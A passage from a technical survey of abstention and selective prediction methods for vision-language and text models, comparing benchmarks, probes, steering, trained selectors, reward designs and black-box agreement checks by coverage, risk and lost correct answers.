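When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to check first whether the evidence was sufficient and the viewpoint reliable, its abstention recall rose from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 48 more correct abstentions and 90 fewer right answers. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on similar scenes improved its results on both unanswerable questions (from 69.3% to 94.7%) and answerable ones (from 53.1% to 74.6%) in new scenes from the same generator. On misleading views, the fine-tuned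 model mostly learned to decline (86.2%) instead of working out the true sizes.

### What a model detects and what it writes

A model's written reasoning can contain the right conclusion without affecting its answer. In preliminary trials for *VisionTrap* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable visual questions, models often identified a question as unanswerable in their reasoning and then gave a confident wrong answer.

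*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) looked for the same gap inside the models. It used a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs of short videos with questions. In each pair, one version has a definite answer and the other does not. In half of the pairs the video changes, because either a wall hides the outcome or the video of an unpredictable process, such as tumbling dice, stops too early. In the other half only the question changes, for example to one about the colour of a ball that does not exist. The models answered in free text, and a panel of three models, one of which was also tested, judged whether each answer was right or an abstention.

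If $A$ is accuracy on answerable questions, $R$ the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines and $F$ the share of answerable ones that it declines, the benchmark's score is

$$\text{PECS}=A\times\max(0,\ R-F).$$

A model with 70% accuracy that declines 40% of the unanswerable questions and 5% of the answerable ones scores $.70\times(.40-.05)=.245$. A model that declines every question, or none, scores zero.

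With a prompt that did not mention abstention, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored .292, the highest of the 16 models. With an instruction to write "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, it scored .467, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a reduced reasoning budget rose from .197 to .568, the highest score with this prompt. Part of the original failure may therefore be due to the prompt's wording, since a model can treat a question as a request for its best guess. The instruction did not help every model equally, and Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, also started to decline 26% of the answerable questions.

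False premises were easier to detect than missing visual evidence. In the unpredictable scenes, without the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 54.6% of the questions with a false premise but only 6.5% of those where the video stopped too early. The gap was much smaller in the scenes with a wall (17.0% against 11.0%), because the altered questions there asked for details missing from the video, which can't be detected from the wording alone.

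Pramono and colleagues then trained linear probes on the models' internal states to separate answerable from unanswerable versions. They trained each probe on one kind of pair and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed merely by detecting a wall. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC over twelve combinations ranged from .57 to .91, with a median of about .83. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers reported results from the layer that did best on each test set. When they limited the unanswerable cases to those the model had answered anyway, the median was still about .82.

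A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal state directly. They took the average difference between the states for unanswerable and answerable versions and added it to the state while the model wrote its answer. With the "I don't know" instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B then declined 54% of answerable questions instead of 11%. Without the instruction, the share rose only from 0% to 1%. The signal can therefore cause abstention, but in this model the effect depends on the prompt. In LLaVA-Video-7B, the change increased abstention even without the instruction.

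*TRAPSBench* concludes that the bottleneck is expression rather than perception. This conclusion fits cases where evidence is missing better than cases where it is misleading. In the spatial study, a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B easily identified which object looked larger, but its accuracy was close to chance for which one was actually larger. Changing the output stage could not supply an answer that is missing from the model's internal state. That state might still contain a separate signal that the view is unreliable, but the researchers did not look for one.

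### CLIP-UP

CLIP-UP gives a VLM an extra signal about how well the image and the text match. The signal comes from Structure-CLIP, a variant of CLIP that better separates texts with similar structure but different meaning. In a multiple-choice question with $n$ options, the method joins the question to each option in turn ("What colour is the sofa? Blue") and computes a vector $v_{s_i}$ for each joined text and a vector $v_I$ for the image. It then multiplies them entry by entry:

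$$u_i=v_I\odot v_{s_i}.$$

The entries of $u_i$ add up to the usual CLIP similarity, but the vector keeps more detail than the sum. A correct option's vector should have high values, while all the vectors should have low values if no option fits the picture. A free-text question has only one vector, which compares the image with the question.

A small trained layer converts these vectors into one additional input to the language model. The rest of the VLM stays unchanged. A stronger version also fine-tunes the VLM through small added weights (LoRA) and feeds the signal into those weights. Training uses pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, with "I cannot answer" as the target answer for the unanswerable ones.

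The table shows the results for InternVL3-8B on Unsolvable Problem Detection and on RGQA, a set of free-text questions. "Both" is dual accuracy.

| Method | Multiple choice: answered | Declined | Both | Free text: answered | Declined | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 14.8% | 10.9% |
| Prompt that allows declining | 86.4% | 80.2% | 70.4% | 67.3% | 55.2% | 35.9% |
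| Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | 86.3% | 82.1% | 71.6% | 67.1% | 61.7% | 39.8% |
| CLIP-UP, extra input only | 84.1% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 67.0% | 57.6% | 38.4% |
| CLIP-UP with LoRA | 85.8% | 90.9% | 79.2% | 66.1% | 67.0% | 42.9% |

The first row contains a zero because the prompt told the model to reply with the letter of the correct option. Allowing the model to decline produces most of the improvement in both formats. The matching signal raises dual accuracy above ordinary fine-tuning by about eight points in multiple choice and three in free text.

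An ablation on LLaVA-1.5-7B also suggests that the matching signal accounts for the smaller part of the method's gain. Vardi and colleagues replaced the vectors with a constant, which made the extra input the same for every question. Dual accuracy was 45.3% with the constant, compared with 51.2% with the real signal and 0.1% for the untrained model. It was 39.0%, lower than with the constant, when an ordinary CLIP model replaced Structure-CLIP. Vardi and colleagues don't expect the method to help with general questions such as "What is in this image?", which match any picture equally well.

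### Dr. No

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that strengthens the model's internal features associated with abstention and needs no outside signal. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents an internal state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set.

1. The researchers made answerable and unanswerable multiple-choice questions from GQA, with "Unanswerable" among the options.
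2. They found the features that were most active when LLaVA-1.6 correctly chose "Unanswerable" (set $A$), and those most active when it correctly answered (set $C$). The final version uses three of each.
3. On a new question, the method adds the first set of directions to the internal state $h$ and subtracts the second while the model processes the prompt:

$$\tilde h=h+g(x)\,\alpha\Big(\sum_{j\in A}\bar d_j-\sum_{j\in C}\bar d_j\Big).$$

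Here $\bar d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The gate $g(x)$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is larger when the abstention features are already active, which is meant to leave answerable questions mostly unaffected.

The table compares dual accuracy on the three cases with two scores that simply reject uncertain answers.

| Method | Right option missing | Options unrelated | Image unrelated |
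|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Average token log-probability | 41.3% | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| Entropy of the output | 40.3% | 49.4% | 54.4% |
| Dr. No | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

Steering did best when the image did not fit the question, by about three points, but the plain scores did much better when the right option was missing. Hasanov and colleagues explain that in the second case the image and question still suggest an answer, so the task is to check whether that answer is listed, and output uncertainty does this better. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), a survey, suggested using the perplexity of a response to find unsolvable questions. The results support this proposal, since perplexity ranks answers in the same order as average log-probability, but the gain over no intervention shrinks from 17 points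 to one when the image is unrelated to the question.

On UNK-VQA, another multiple-choice set, Dr. No correctly declined 50.3% of unanswerable questions and correctly answered 31.5% of answerable ones. For the entropy score, the figures were 49.8% and 29.0%. The difference is small, and both methods decline or wrongly answer most answerable questions.

### First-token probes and the price of abstention

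*The First to Know* (2024) trains a linear classifier on the logits for the first token of a VLM's answer to recognise unanswerable visual questions. The rationale for using the first token is that later tokens depend on the words already written, so the model becomes more confident in whatever answer it has begun. The classifier needs no access to hidden states and no extra pass through the model.

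How much such a probe costs in lost answers depends on its threshold. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, measured this with a method called ReFrain. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions, and computes

$$s(x)=w^{\top}\phi(x)+b,$$

where $\phi(x)$ contains the first-token logits and a low score suggests that the question is unanswerable. If $s(x)$ is below the threshold, the system replaces the model's choice with "none of the above", which appears among the options. Otherwise it leaves the choice alone. ReFrain can therefore lose a right answer but never correct a wrong one.

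The operator sets a limit on how many correct answers may be lost on a calibration set, then picks the highest threshold that stays within it. The table shows the effect on 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable test questions. These counts include each ordering of the same options as a separate question.

| Threshold | Unanswerable questions declined | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | 54.6% | 0 |
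| Budget 0% | 61.9% | 0 |
| Budget 0.1% | 66.8% | 0 |
| Budget 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 |
| Budget 1% | 82.9% | 70 |
| Default (probability .5) | 92.2% | 298 |

The default threshold loses 6% of the approximately 4,900 right answers the model gave before the probe. Compared with the 0.5% budget, this threshold catches about 915 more unanswerable questions and loses 290 more right answers. That looks like a good trade-off because nearly half of the test questions are unanswerable. If only 5% were, the default threshold would catch about 90 more unanswerable questions in every 10,000 and lose about 490 more right answers.

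The budget limits lost answers but not risk. With a budget of 0.5%, the system answers about 1,310 unanswerable questions, so at least 21% of the answers it gives are wrong. At the default threshold, at least 8% are wrong. A budget of zero gives a different kind of guarantee from the earlier certificates. If the groups of related images are exchangeable, the chance of losing any right answer in a new group is at most 1 in 184, because the calibration set has 183 groups.

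ReFrain also allows a direct comparison of error predictors with answerability detectors, because any score can replace the probe. BICR, the method trained with black images, predicts whether the answer is right. ACR does too, by combining MaxProb with a trained prediction of correctness. All rows use the 0.5% budget.

| Score | What it estimates | Unanswerable questions declined | Right answers lost |
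|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probe | answerability | 74.1% | 8 |
| CLIP-UP's vectors, used in a classifier | answerability | 56.6% | 8 |
| BICR | correctness | 58.2% | 10 |
| ACR | correctness | 67.2% | 36 |
| MaxProb | correctness | 59.3% | 14 |

BICR and ACR separated right from wrong answers well, with AUROCs of .904 and .913. Yet the model declined 54.6% of unanswerable questions on its own, and BICR added less than four points to that, while the first-token probe added 19. Predicting errors well over all thresholds did not mean detecting unanswerable questions well at low loss. Zhang cautions that the scores differ in their inputs and training as well as in their target, and the weak result for CLIP-UP's vectors shows that training on answerability is not enough by itself.

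### What carries over to free text?

ReFrain's advantage is mostly in cases that depend on a list of options. With the 0.5% budget, it declined 85.4% of questions with unrelated options and 60.5% of those with the right option missing, while CLIP-UP with LoRA declined 77.4% and 38.8%. CLIP-UP declined more of the questions with unrelated images, 76.8% against ReFrain's 68.4%, although it lost five right answers there and ReFrain lost one. On science diagrams not used in development, both did much worse with unrelated images, with ReFrain declining 33.7% and CLIP-UP 42.4%.

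Displaying "none of the above" as an option also makes the task easier. It indicates that a question may have no answer, and because the first token is then the letter of an option, the logits already compare every choice, including that one. In free text, the first token may be an uninformative word such as "The". The spatial study found almost the same results for Gemini 2.5 Flash without displayed options, but the model had to reply with a single word from a small set that included "unsure", which is far from free text.

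A system can replace an answer with a fixed refusal in any answer format. The budget rule, which limits how many right answers the system may withhold, also works in any format, provided the operator can tell which calibration answers were right. If exact match marks a correct answer such as "a navy couch" as wrong, withholding it doesn't count against the budget. The operator then sets the threshold too high, and the system withholds more right answers than the budget allows.

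A fixed refusal can also discard a good answer. If someone asks about the dog's collar in a picture with no dog, the question is unanswerable as posed, but the model's reply "There is no dog in the picture" would be correct and more useful than "I cannot answer". A multiple-choice test doesn't allow such a reply, and using a probe to block answers to every unanswerable question would remove it.

When models write their own answers, getting them to decline unanswerable questions can greatly reduce their accuracy on answerable ones. With CLIP-UP's extra input, LLaVA-1.5-7B declined 77% of the unanswerable questions in RGQA, up from 11%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 68% to 40%. Just adding a sentence to the prompt that allowed Ovis2-16B to decline raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 12% to 94% and lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 70%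 to 29%.

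## What can be gained with access to the answering model?

An operator who can train the answering model, or at least read its hidden states, can do more than set a threshold on its output. The selector trained in the 2022 study already used this access, but it could learn only from questions that the answering model had never seen, and it needed many of them. Reserving those questions for the selector leaves less data for training the answering model.

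### Learning from Your Peers

The simplest alternative is to train both networks on all the data, using the accuracy of the model's answers to the training questions as the selector's target. This fails when the model has memorised many of those answers. Dancette and colleagues report that CLIP-ViL was 87.4% accurate on its training questions but only 70.7% on the test questions. A selector trained on those answers therefore learns from an error rate less than half that of the test questions. It also learns to give high confidence to kinds of question that the model gets right only from memory.

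Their method, Learning from Your Peers (LYP), takes the targets from models that have not seen the questions:

1. The researchers divide all 529,895 training questions into ten parts that share no images.
2. They train ten models of the same type, the peers, each on a different set of nine parts.
3. Each peer answers the questions in the part it has not seen, and its answers get the usual VQA accuracy scores.
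4. The researchers train the final answering model on all ten parts and freeze it.
5. The selector reads the final model's internal representations for each training question and learns to predict the score that the peer received.

Suppose a training picture shows four umbrellas and the question is how many there are. The final model has learned this example and answers "4", but the peer answers "3" and scores zero, so the selector's target is zero. That target is wrong for the final model's answer, but the selector learns from it that the model often miscounts in pictures like this one.

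LYP needs eleven training runs instead of one, but only the final model and its selector are needed at inference. It may also work with fewer peers. For OFA-Base, coverage at 1% risk was 27.6% with two peers and 27.7% with ten, probably because this pretrained model was almost as accurate after training on half the data.

The table shows coverage at 1% risk on VQA-v2 questions alone and on a mixture in which 10% come from AdVQA, the adversarial set.

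| Selector | CLIP-ViL | CLIP-ViL, mixed | OFA-Base | OFA-Base, mixed | OFA-Large | OFA-Large, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 5.5% | 2.6% | 14.9% | 1.7% | 16.3% | 1.3% |
| Trained on held-out questions | 15.8% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 18.3% | 30.9% | 23.5% |
| Trained on the model's own training answers | 6.5% | 3.0% | 26.6% | 19.7% | 31.5% | 22.7% |
| LYP | 18.4% | 15.2% | 27.7% | 21.6% | 32.9% | 25.4% |

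Training the selector on the model's own answers was nearly useless for CLIP-ViL but worked well for the OFA models, which had memorised less. OFA-Base's accuracy was 82.9% on its training questions and 75.2% on the test questions. Learning from Your Peers (LYP) therefore matters most for models that overfit.

MaxProb and LYP rank the same answers here, so the whole difference between them comes from better selection. The held-out selector was tested with an answering model trained on less data, so selection may not explain the whole difference between it and LYP. Dancette and colleagues also tested an intermediate version, which keeps the older answering model but trains the selector on all the questions. Its coverage was 26.0% for OFA-Base and 32.1% for OFA-Large. For both models, a little under 60% of LYP's gain over the held-out selector came from giving the selector more data, and the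 rest came with the retrained answering model.

Training the answering model and the selector together, as SelectiveNet does for image classification, left OFA-Base's accuracy almost unchanged but reduced coverage at 1% risk from 26.6% to 16.0%. Dancette and colleagues suggest that the selector has trouble learning while both its inputs and its targets keep changing.

### How far LYP helps with unfamiliar questions

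LYP's advantage shrinks as the share of unfamiliar questions grows. With OFA-Large, its coverage at 1% risk fell to 9.4% when a third of the questions came from AdVQA, 3.5% when half did, and 0.1% when two thirds did. The selector trained on held-out questions covered 9.2%, 5.6% and 3.0%, so it did better on the two hardest mixtures.

LYP also does not solve the problem of carrying a threshold over to different data. Dancette and colleagues set thresholds for 1% risk on VQA-v2 and applied them to the mixture with 10% AdVQA. The risk for OFA-Large rose to 1.47% with LYP and 1.57% with MaxProb, although LYP answered more than twice as many questions (30.2% against 13.9%).

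A more accurate answering model can lower Effective Reliability. When a third of the questions came from AdVQA and each wrong answer carried a 100-point penalty, OFA-Large with LYP scored −12.9, below the 0 that a system would score by never answering. CLIP-ViL with LYP scored 3.4.

Two remedies from other fields barely changed coverage. Kamath and colleagues slightly improved a text selector by adding unfamiliar examples to its training data. When Dancette and colleagues tried this with questions from OK-VQA and VizWiz, OFA-Base's coverage at 1% risk on the 10% mixture fell from 19.0% to 18.5%. Using scores that measure how far an input lies from the training data changed coverage by less than one point.

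New questions that differ more from the training data do not always reduce coverage more. AdVQA uses pictures from the same collection as VQA-v2, while VizWiz differs in both pictures and questions. In equal mixtures with VQA-v2, OFA-Base was less accurate with VizWiz than with AdVQA (48% against 60%), yet with LYP it covered more questions at 1% risk (11.8% against 4.0%). A blurred phone photograph is easier to recognise as unfamiliar than a trick question about an ordinary picture.

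### Variational VQA

A selector can only use what the answering model's representations contain. Variational VQA, from Wieczorek and colleagues, instead changes how the answering model learns, so that the model's own probabilities become more useful for selection.

Ordinary training finds one value for each weight $\theta$ in the network. Variational training finds a normal distribution $q$ for each weight, with a mean and a variance, by minimising

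$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\bar\ell(\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The first term is the average training loss when the weights are drawn at random from $q$, scaled by a constant $\lambda$. The second penalises the distance between $q$ and a broad starting distribution $p$. A weight gets a small variance if changing it slightly would raise the loss sharply, and a large variance if the training data barely constrain its value.

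To answer a question, the system draws 64 complete sets of weights and runs the network once with each. It averages the 64 probabilities of every answer on the list and picks the answer $\kappa$ with the highest average $\bar\mu_\kappa$. The confidence score is that average minus the standard deviation of the 64 probabilities,

$$g(x)=\bar\mu_\kappa(x)-\bar\sigma_\kappa(x).$$

With four draws instead of 64, two questions might look like this:

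| Question | Probability of the chosen answer in each draw | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the umbrella open? | .78, .80, .80, .82 | .80 | .02 | .78 |
| Is the dog asleep? | .62, .65, .95, .98 | .80 | .19 | .61 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the system would answer both questions if it used the mean alone, but only the one about the umbrella if it first subtracted the standard deviation.

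Chow's rule would treat the two questions alike if each answer's true probability of being right were .80. Subtracting the standard deviation can improve the ranking only if answers that vary more between draws are wrong more often than their average suggests. Wieczorek and colleagues chose it over the variance because it worked best in their tests.

They tested ViLT and two sizes of BEiT-3 on VQA-v2. They also tested BEiT-3 on NLVR2, a set of true-or-false statements about photographs. All results are averages over three training runs. The table shows coverage at 1% risk.

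| Method | Runs per question | ViLT, VQA-v2 | BEiT-3 base, VQA-v2 | BEiT-3 large, VQA-v2 | BEiT-3 base, NLVR2 | BEiT-3 large, NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MaxProb | 1 | 10.6% | 18.6% | 32.2% | 11.6% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary training, dropout | 64 | 16.6% | 20.1% | 34.5% | 16.0% | 44.7% |
| Variational, mean weights only | 1 | 13.3% | 22.0% | 35.4% | 15.6% | 31.1% |
| Variational, average of draws | 64 | 19.2% | 23.9% | 36.0% | 22.2% | 48.2% |
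| Variational, average minus standard deviation | 64 | 19.7% | 24.7% | 37.1% | 23.4% | 49.2% |

Accuracy on VQA-v2 rose by at most 0.4 points, so the coverage gains of five to nine points come almost entirely from better selection. The standard deviation accounts for about one point or less of these gains. It adds more when the risk limit is stricter, about five points on NLVR2 at a risk of 0.5%.

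Most of the extra computation comes from running the model 64 times per question. Training takes about as much computation as before, though Wieczorek and colleagues say that finding good settings takes more work. An operator who can run the model only once per question can use the mean of each weight. On VQA-v2 this preserved between 30% and 65% of the gain, but for BEiT-3 large on NLVR2 it lowered coverage by ten points.

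An ensemble of three ordinarily trained models competes well with Variational VQA on the largest network, BEiT-3 large. On VQA-v2, the ensemble covered 37.0% of questions at 1% risk, practically the same as Variational VQA, and 66.3% at 5% risk, compared with 64.7% for Variational VQA. The ensemble requires three training runs, but far fewer than 64 runs per question. With ViLT, however, it covered only 12.3% at 1% risk.

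In these experiments, LYP and Variational VQA are tested only on models whose possible answers are fixed in advance. ViLT and BEiT-3 choose from a list, while OFA generates text but its decoder allows only answers from a fixed vocabulary. With free text, Variational VQA would have to group answers by meaning before averaging their probabilities.

### Better answers or better abstention?

Abstention training also teaches the model itself to write "I don't know," but its results are hard to compare with a selector's. For example, a model that answers 5% of questions with 1% risk may be no better at abstaining than one that answers 80% with 10% risk, because the second model might also reach 1% risk if it answered only its most confident 5%.

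Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, therefore compared the methods' risks at equal coverage, adjusting the selector's threshold until it answered as many questions as the abstention-trained model. Three text-only language models answered three sets of factual questions in free text, and another language model marked the answers.

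At equal coverage, a method can lower risk by producing fewer wrong answers or by withholding more of them. Suppose the starting model gets $E$ of $N$ questions wrong. Training corrects $F$ of these answers and spoils $B$ answers that were right, and the system withholds answers to $W$ questions that the starting model got wrong. At coverage $c$, the risk is

$$r(c)=\frac{E-(F-B)-W}{cN}.$$

If a model initially gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and coverage is 70%, a selector that leaves the answers alone and withholds 24 of the wrong ones leaves 16 errors among the 70 answered questions, a risk of 23%. An abstention-trained model that withholds equally well, but also corrects six of the remaining wrong answers and makes two correct ones wrong, leaves 12 errors, a risk of 17%. This reduction could be mistaken for better abstention, although it comes entirely from the changed answers.

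TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rewarded answers more likely. Correct answers earn the highest reward, wrong answers the lowest, and abstentions a reward in between. Of the questions that the TruthRL models declined, the starting models had got 84.3% wrong on average. Using semantic entropy to decide which questions the starting models should decline worked just as well, with 84.6% of the declined questions answered wrong, while average token log-probability reached only 59.5%. Most of TruthRL's remaining advantage over a good selector therefore came from better answers.

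### TAPS

If abstention training helps mainly by improving the answers, an operator can train for accuracy and leave abstention to a separate selector. Zhang and colleagues call this approach TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). Reinforcement learning gives the model 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no option to abstain. A logistic regression probe then uses the hidden state at the last token of each answer to predict whether the answer is right.

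The table shows average risk over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Each row gives the risk at the coverage of the abstention method it names, and the TruthRL row averages three versions with different rewards for abstaining.

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Starting model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
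| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning, which uses supervised fine-tuning, and UCPO, another reinforcement learning method, did worse than a probe on the starting model. Results for TAPS and TruthRL were closer. TAPS had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, but these cover only nine settings, each tested with three rewards. Its average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering. On that model, TAPS's risk was 5.1 points lower than TruthRL's, while on the other two it was 0.3 points higher.

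Training for accuracy raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often made the model's own confidence scores worse at ranking its answers, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe held up better because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. They appear to have refitted it on the answering model's training questions, an approach that failed for CLIP-ViL, so fitting it to targets from peer models might improve it further.

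These results support separating the two tasks, but they don't show that TAPS would reach the low risks discussed for VQA. Average risks were above 20%, and the questions had no images. A probe on a VLM would also have to detect when an answer doesn't depend on the image, which Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking is meant to train it to do.

### Rewards for abstaining

In principle, the reward for abstaining sets how cautious a model becomes. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $r$ for an abstention, answering earns $2p-1$ on average if the answer is right with probability $p$. The model should therefore answer when

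$$p>\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of $(1-r)/2$. The three abstention rewards tested for TruthRL, −.5, 0 and .5, correspond to thresholds of .25, .50 and .75. A threshold of .99 would need a reward of .98.

Changing the abstention reward had little effect on coverage, which differed by less than five points between the three TruthRL versions in eight of the nine settings. A lower reward for abstaining didn't always make the model answer more. A selector can make such a model more cautious afterwards, but it can't recover answers that the model has declined to give. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which also studies text models, reaches the opposite conclusion, describing the abstention reward as a direct and effective control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. How much control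 the reward gives may depend on the training set-up, whereas a threshold on a separate score can always be moved.

Rewarding calibration alone can make a model less accurate, because a wrong answer given with zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a text model trained only on the Brier score ended with an accuracy of 0.6% and an expected calibration error of .009. A reward called Log-1 avoided this collapse and reached 72.5% accuracy, with a calibration error of .061 against .457 for a reward based only on correctness. But the Log-1 model was hardly better than the correctness-only model at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, with an AUROC of .671 against .666.

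*SAVOR* (2026) trains VLMs on about 100,000 prompts, mostly from standard VQA datasets, using reinforcement learning with rewards for calibration and abstention. Its main results cover hallucination, calibration and general capability. All three can improve because the model answers better, so they don't establish that it also abstains better at a given coverage. The calibration-trained VLM that Yang and colleagues examined gives stronger evidence that training can improve selection, though that evidence is a higher AUROC, not higher coverage at 1% risk.

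### When the answering model changes

A selector that reads hidden states depends on the model that produces them. It can't run on another model whose hidden states are a different size. Fine-tuning a model keeps the size the same, but it can change what each direction in the hidden state represents, and it also changes which questions the model answers correctly.

The experiments on new or updated models avoid this problem by fitting the selector again. Zhang and colleagues refit it for every trained version of a model, and Zhang fits ReFrain's scorer and threshold separately for each answering model. Their results show that the fitting procedure works on other models, but not that a selector fitted to one model works on another. Even the procedure may not work on every model, because training a selector on the model's answers to its own training data gave opposite results for CLIP-ViL and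 OFA.

The ranking of cases holds up better under a change of data than under a change of model. In *You Only Pass Once* (2026), a probe on a text model learned to abstain on one dataset and still ranked cases on another with an AUROC of .93, but its built-in threshold did not transfer.

The methods differ greatly in how much work they require when the answering model is updated. For a probe, the operator must collect and mark a new set of answers, then fit a small classifier, which takes little computing. LYP requires new peers as well as a new selector, and Variational VQA requires training the new answering model with the variational method from the start. With every method, the operator must also set the threshold again.

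## What can be done when only the model's output is visible?

An operator who can reach a model only through a commercial interface cannot use a selector that reads hidden states. Some interfaces also do not provide token probabilities, which MaxProb and every score based on sequence probability need. Ortiz could get them for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Rodriguez and Rohrbach could not for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini-3-Pro, and they cite a developer-forum thread about the removal of these probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Part of these models' reasoning text is also hidden. The operator can still ask the model more questions or have a second model examine its answer.

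### Questions that should lead to the same answer

Khan and Fu test whether a model repeats its answer when the question changes but the answer should not.

1. The VLM $f$ answers question $q$ about image $v$ with $a_0$.
2. A small question generator receives the image and $a_0$, but not the original question. It writes a new question $q'$ to which $a_0$ should be the answer.
3. The VLM answers $q'$.
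4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 with $k$ generated questions and computes the share of matching answers:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[f(q'_i,v)=a_0].$$

Suppose the VLM counts three umbrellas in a picture of four. The generator writes five questions to which "3" should be the answer, such as "How many umbrellas are on the beach?". If the VLM answers "3" to two of them and differently to the other three, agreement is 0.4.

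Khan and Fu built the generator from BLIP and trained it on VQA-v2 to produce questions from images and answers. Many of its questions are not rephrasings. For a surfing picture and the answer "water", it produced "where is the surfboard?" and "what is the man surfing on?". Khan and Fu found it surprising that agreement was still informative. Agreement is probably not very informative when the answer is "yes", because the generator can produce a question about anything true of the picture. Checking agreement can also miss errors caused by a language prior. If the VLM answers "yellow" for the blue banana, the generator will probably produce a question about the banana's colour, and the VLM will answer "yellow" again.

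As agreement increased, accuracy on the original question rose on VQA-v2, OK-VQA and AdVQA, with the smallest rise on the adversarial AdVQA. To test the effect on selective prediction, Khan and Fu grouped questions by how many of five generated questions produced the original answer. The table shows BLIP's coverage on OK-VQA at five levels of risk.

| Matching answers | 10% risk | 15% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
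|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 11% | 18% | 25% | 40% | 61% |
| At least 1 | 13% | 22% | 30% | 47% | 74% |
| At least 2 | 14% | 23% | 33% | 51% | 78% |
| At least 3 | 16% | 26% | 37% | 56% | 84% |
| At least 4 | 18% | 28% | 38% | 59% | 88% |
| All 5 | 19% | 31% | 44% | 65% | 95% |

The first row uses BLIP's confidence alone. Requiring full agreement seems to raise coverage at 10% risk from 11% to 19%, but coverage in each row is a share of that row's own group of questions. In a more detailed table, the bottom row reaches 100% coverage at 45% risk, although only about 40% of all OK-VQA questions had five matching answers. At 10% risk, 19% of this group is about 8% of all questions, less than the 11% covered using confidence alone.

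Khan and Fu describe the other five levels of agreement as roughly equal in size, so each contains about 12% of the questions. These shares give the following estimates of coverage over the whole dataset.

| Matching answers | Share of questions | 10% risk | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 100% | 11% | 25% | 40% | 61% |
| At least 1 | 88% | 11% | 26% | 41% | 65% |
| At least 3 | 64% | 10% | 24% | 36% | 54% |
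| All 5 | 40% | 8% | 18% | 26% | 38% |

Requiring full agreement therefore lowers coverage at every risk level. Rejecting only the questions with no matching answer may raise coverage slightly at lenient risk levels, but the group sizes are too approximate to be sure.

Coverage within a group rises whenever a filter removes more wrong answers than right ones. If the system kept only the 40% of BLIP's answers with the highest confidence, coverage within that group would be 28% at 10% risk, even though the system would answer the same questions as before. This apparent gain is larger than the one from agreement.

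The table also depends on BLIP's confidence, which still ranks the answers within each group but may not be available through the interface. With agreement alone, the strictest rule is to answer only when all five answers match. On OK-VQA, between 40% and 45% of those answers are wrong, compared with 52% of all answers. At the same coverage, selecting answers by BLIP's confidence gives a risk of 30%.

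Agreement helps even less on AdVQA. At 30% risk, coverage is 4% among questions with full agreement and 9% among all questions. On VQA-v2, coverage at 1% risk is 70% within the full-agreement group and 55% overall, so restricting answers to that group would raise overall coverage only if it contained more than 79% of the questions. Khan and Fu say it is the largest group but do not state its size.

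The results do show that agreement tracks accuracy and ranks answers differently than confidence does. An operator without token probabilities could therefore use it as a rough warning, though this takes five more calls to the VLM. The generator can be much smaller than the model being tested. One with about 200 million parameters also identified riskier questions for BLIP-2, whose language model has 11 billion.

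### Looking for more evidence before abstaining

*Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024) presents ReCoVERR, a method meant to reduce unnecessary abstention. When a VLM has low confidence in an answer, ReCoVERR prompts it with related questions about the image and returns the original answer if it finds enough supporting evidence. For example, a VLM may have low confidence in its answer that a man is about to play tennis. If it then answers that he is holding a racket and standing on a court, the system can return the original answer instead of abstaining.

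Each extra question may bring out a detail that the VLM's first answer missed, but the VLM can also repeat its mistake. Auxiliary questions about the blue banana may confirm that the object is a fruit and a banana, which makes the wrong answer, "yellow", look better supported. Answering more of the uncertain questions can also raise the risk, so the operator has to measure the risk again with the auxiliary questions in use.

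Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested ReCoVERR on answers from Pixel-Reasoner, the open VLM that did badly with log-probabilities on unfamiliar benchmarks. The search was limited to 100 auxiliary questions, in ten rounds of ten. Pixel-Reasoner answered them, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open VLM, evaluated the evidence. The original answers stayed fixed, so only their ranking could improve.

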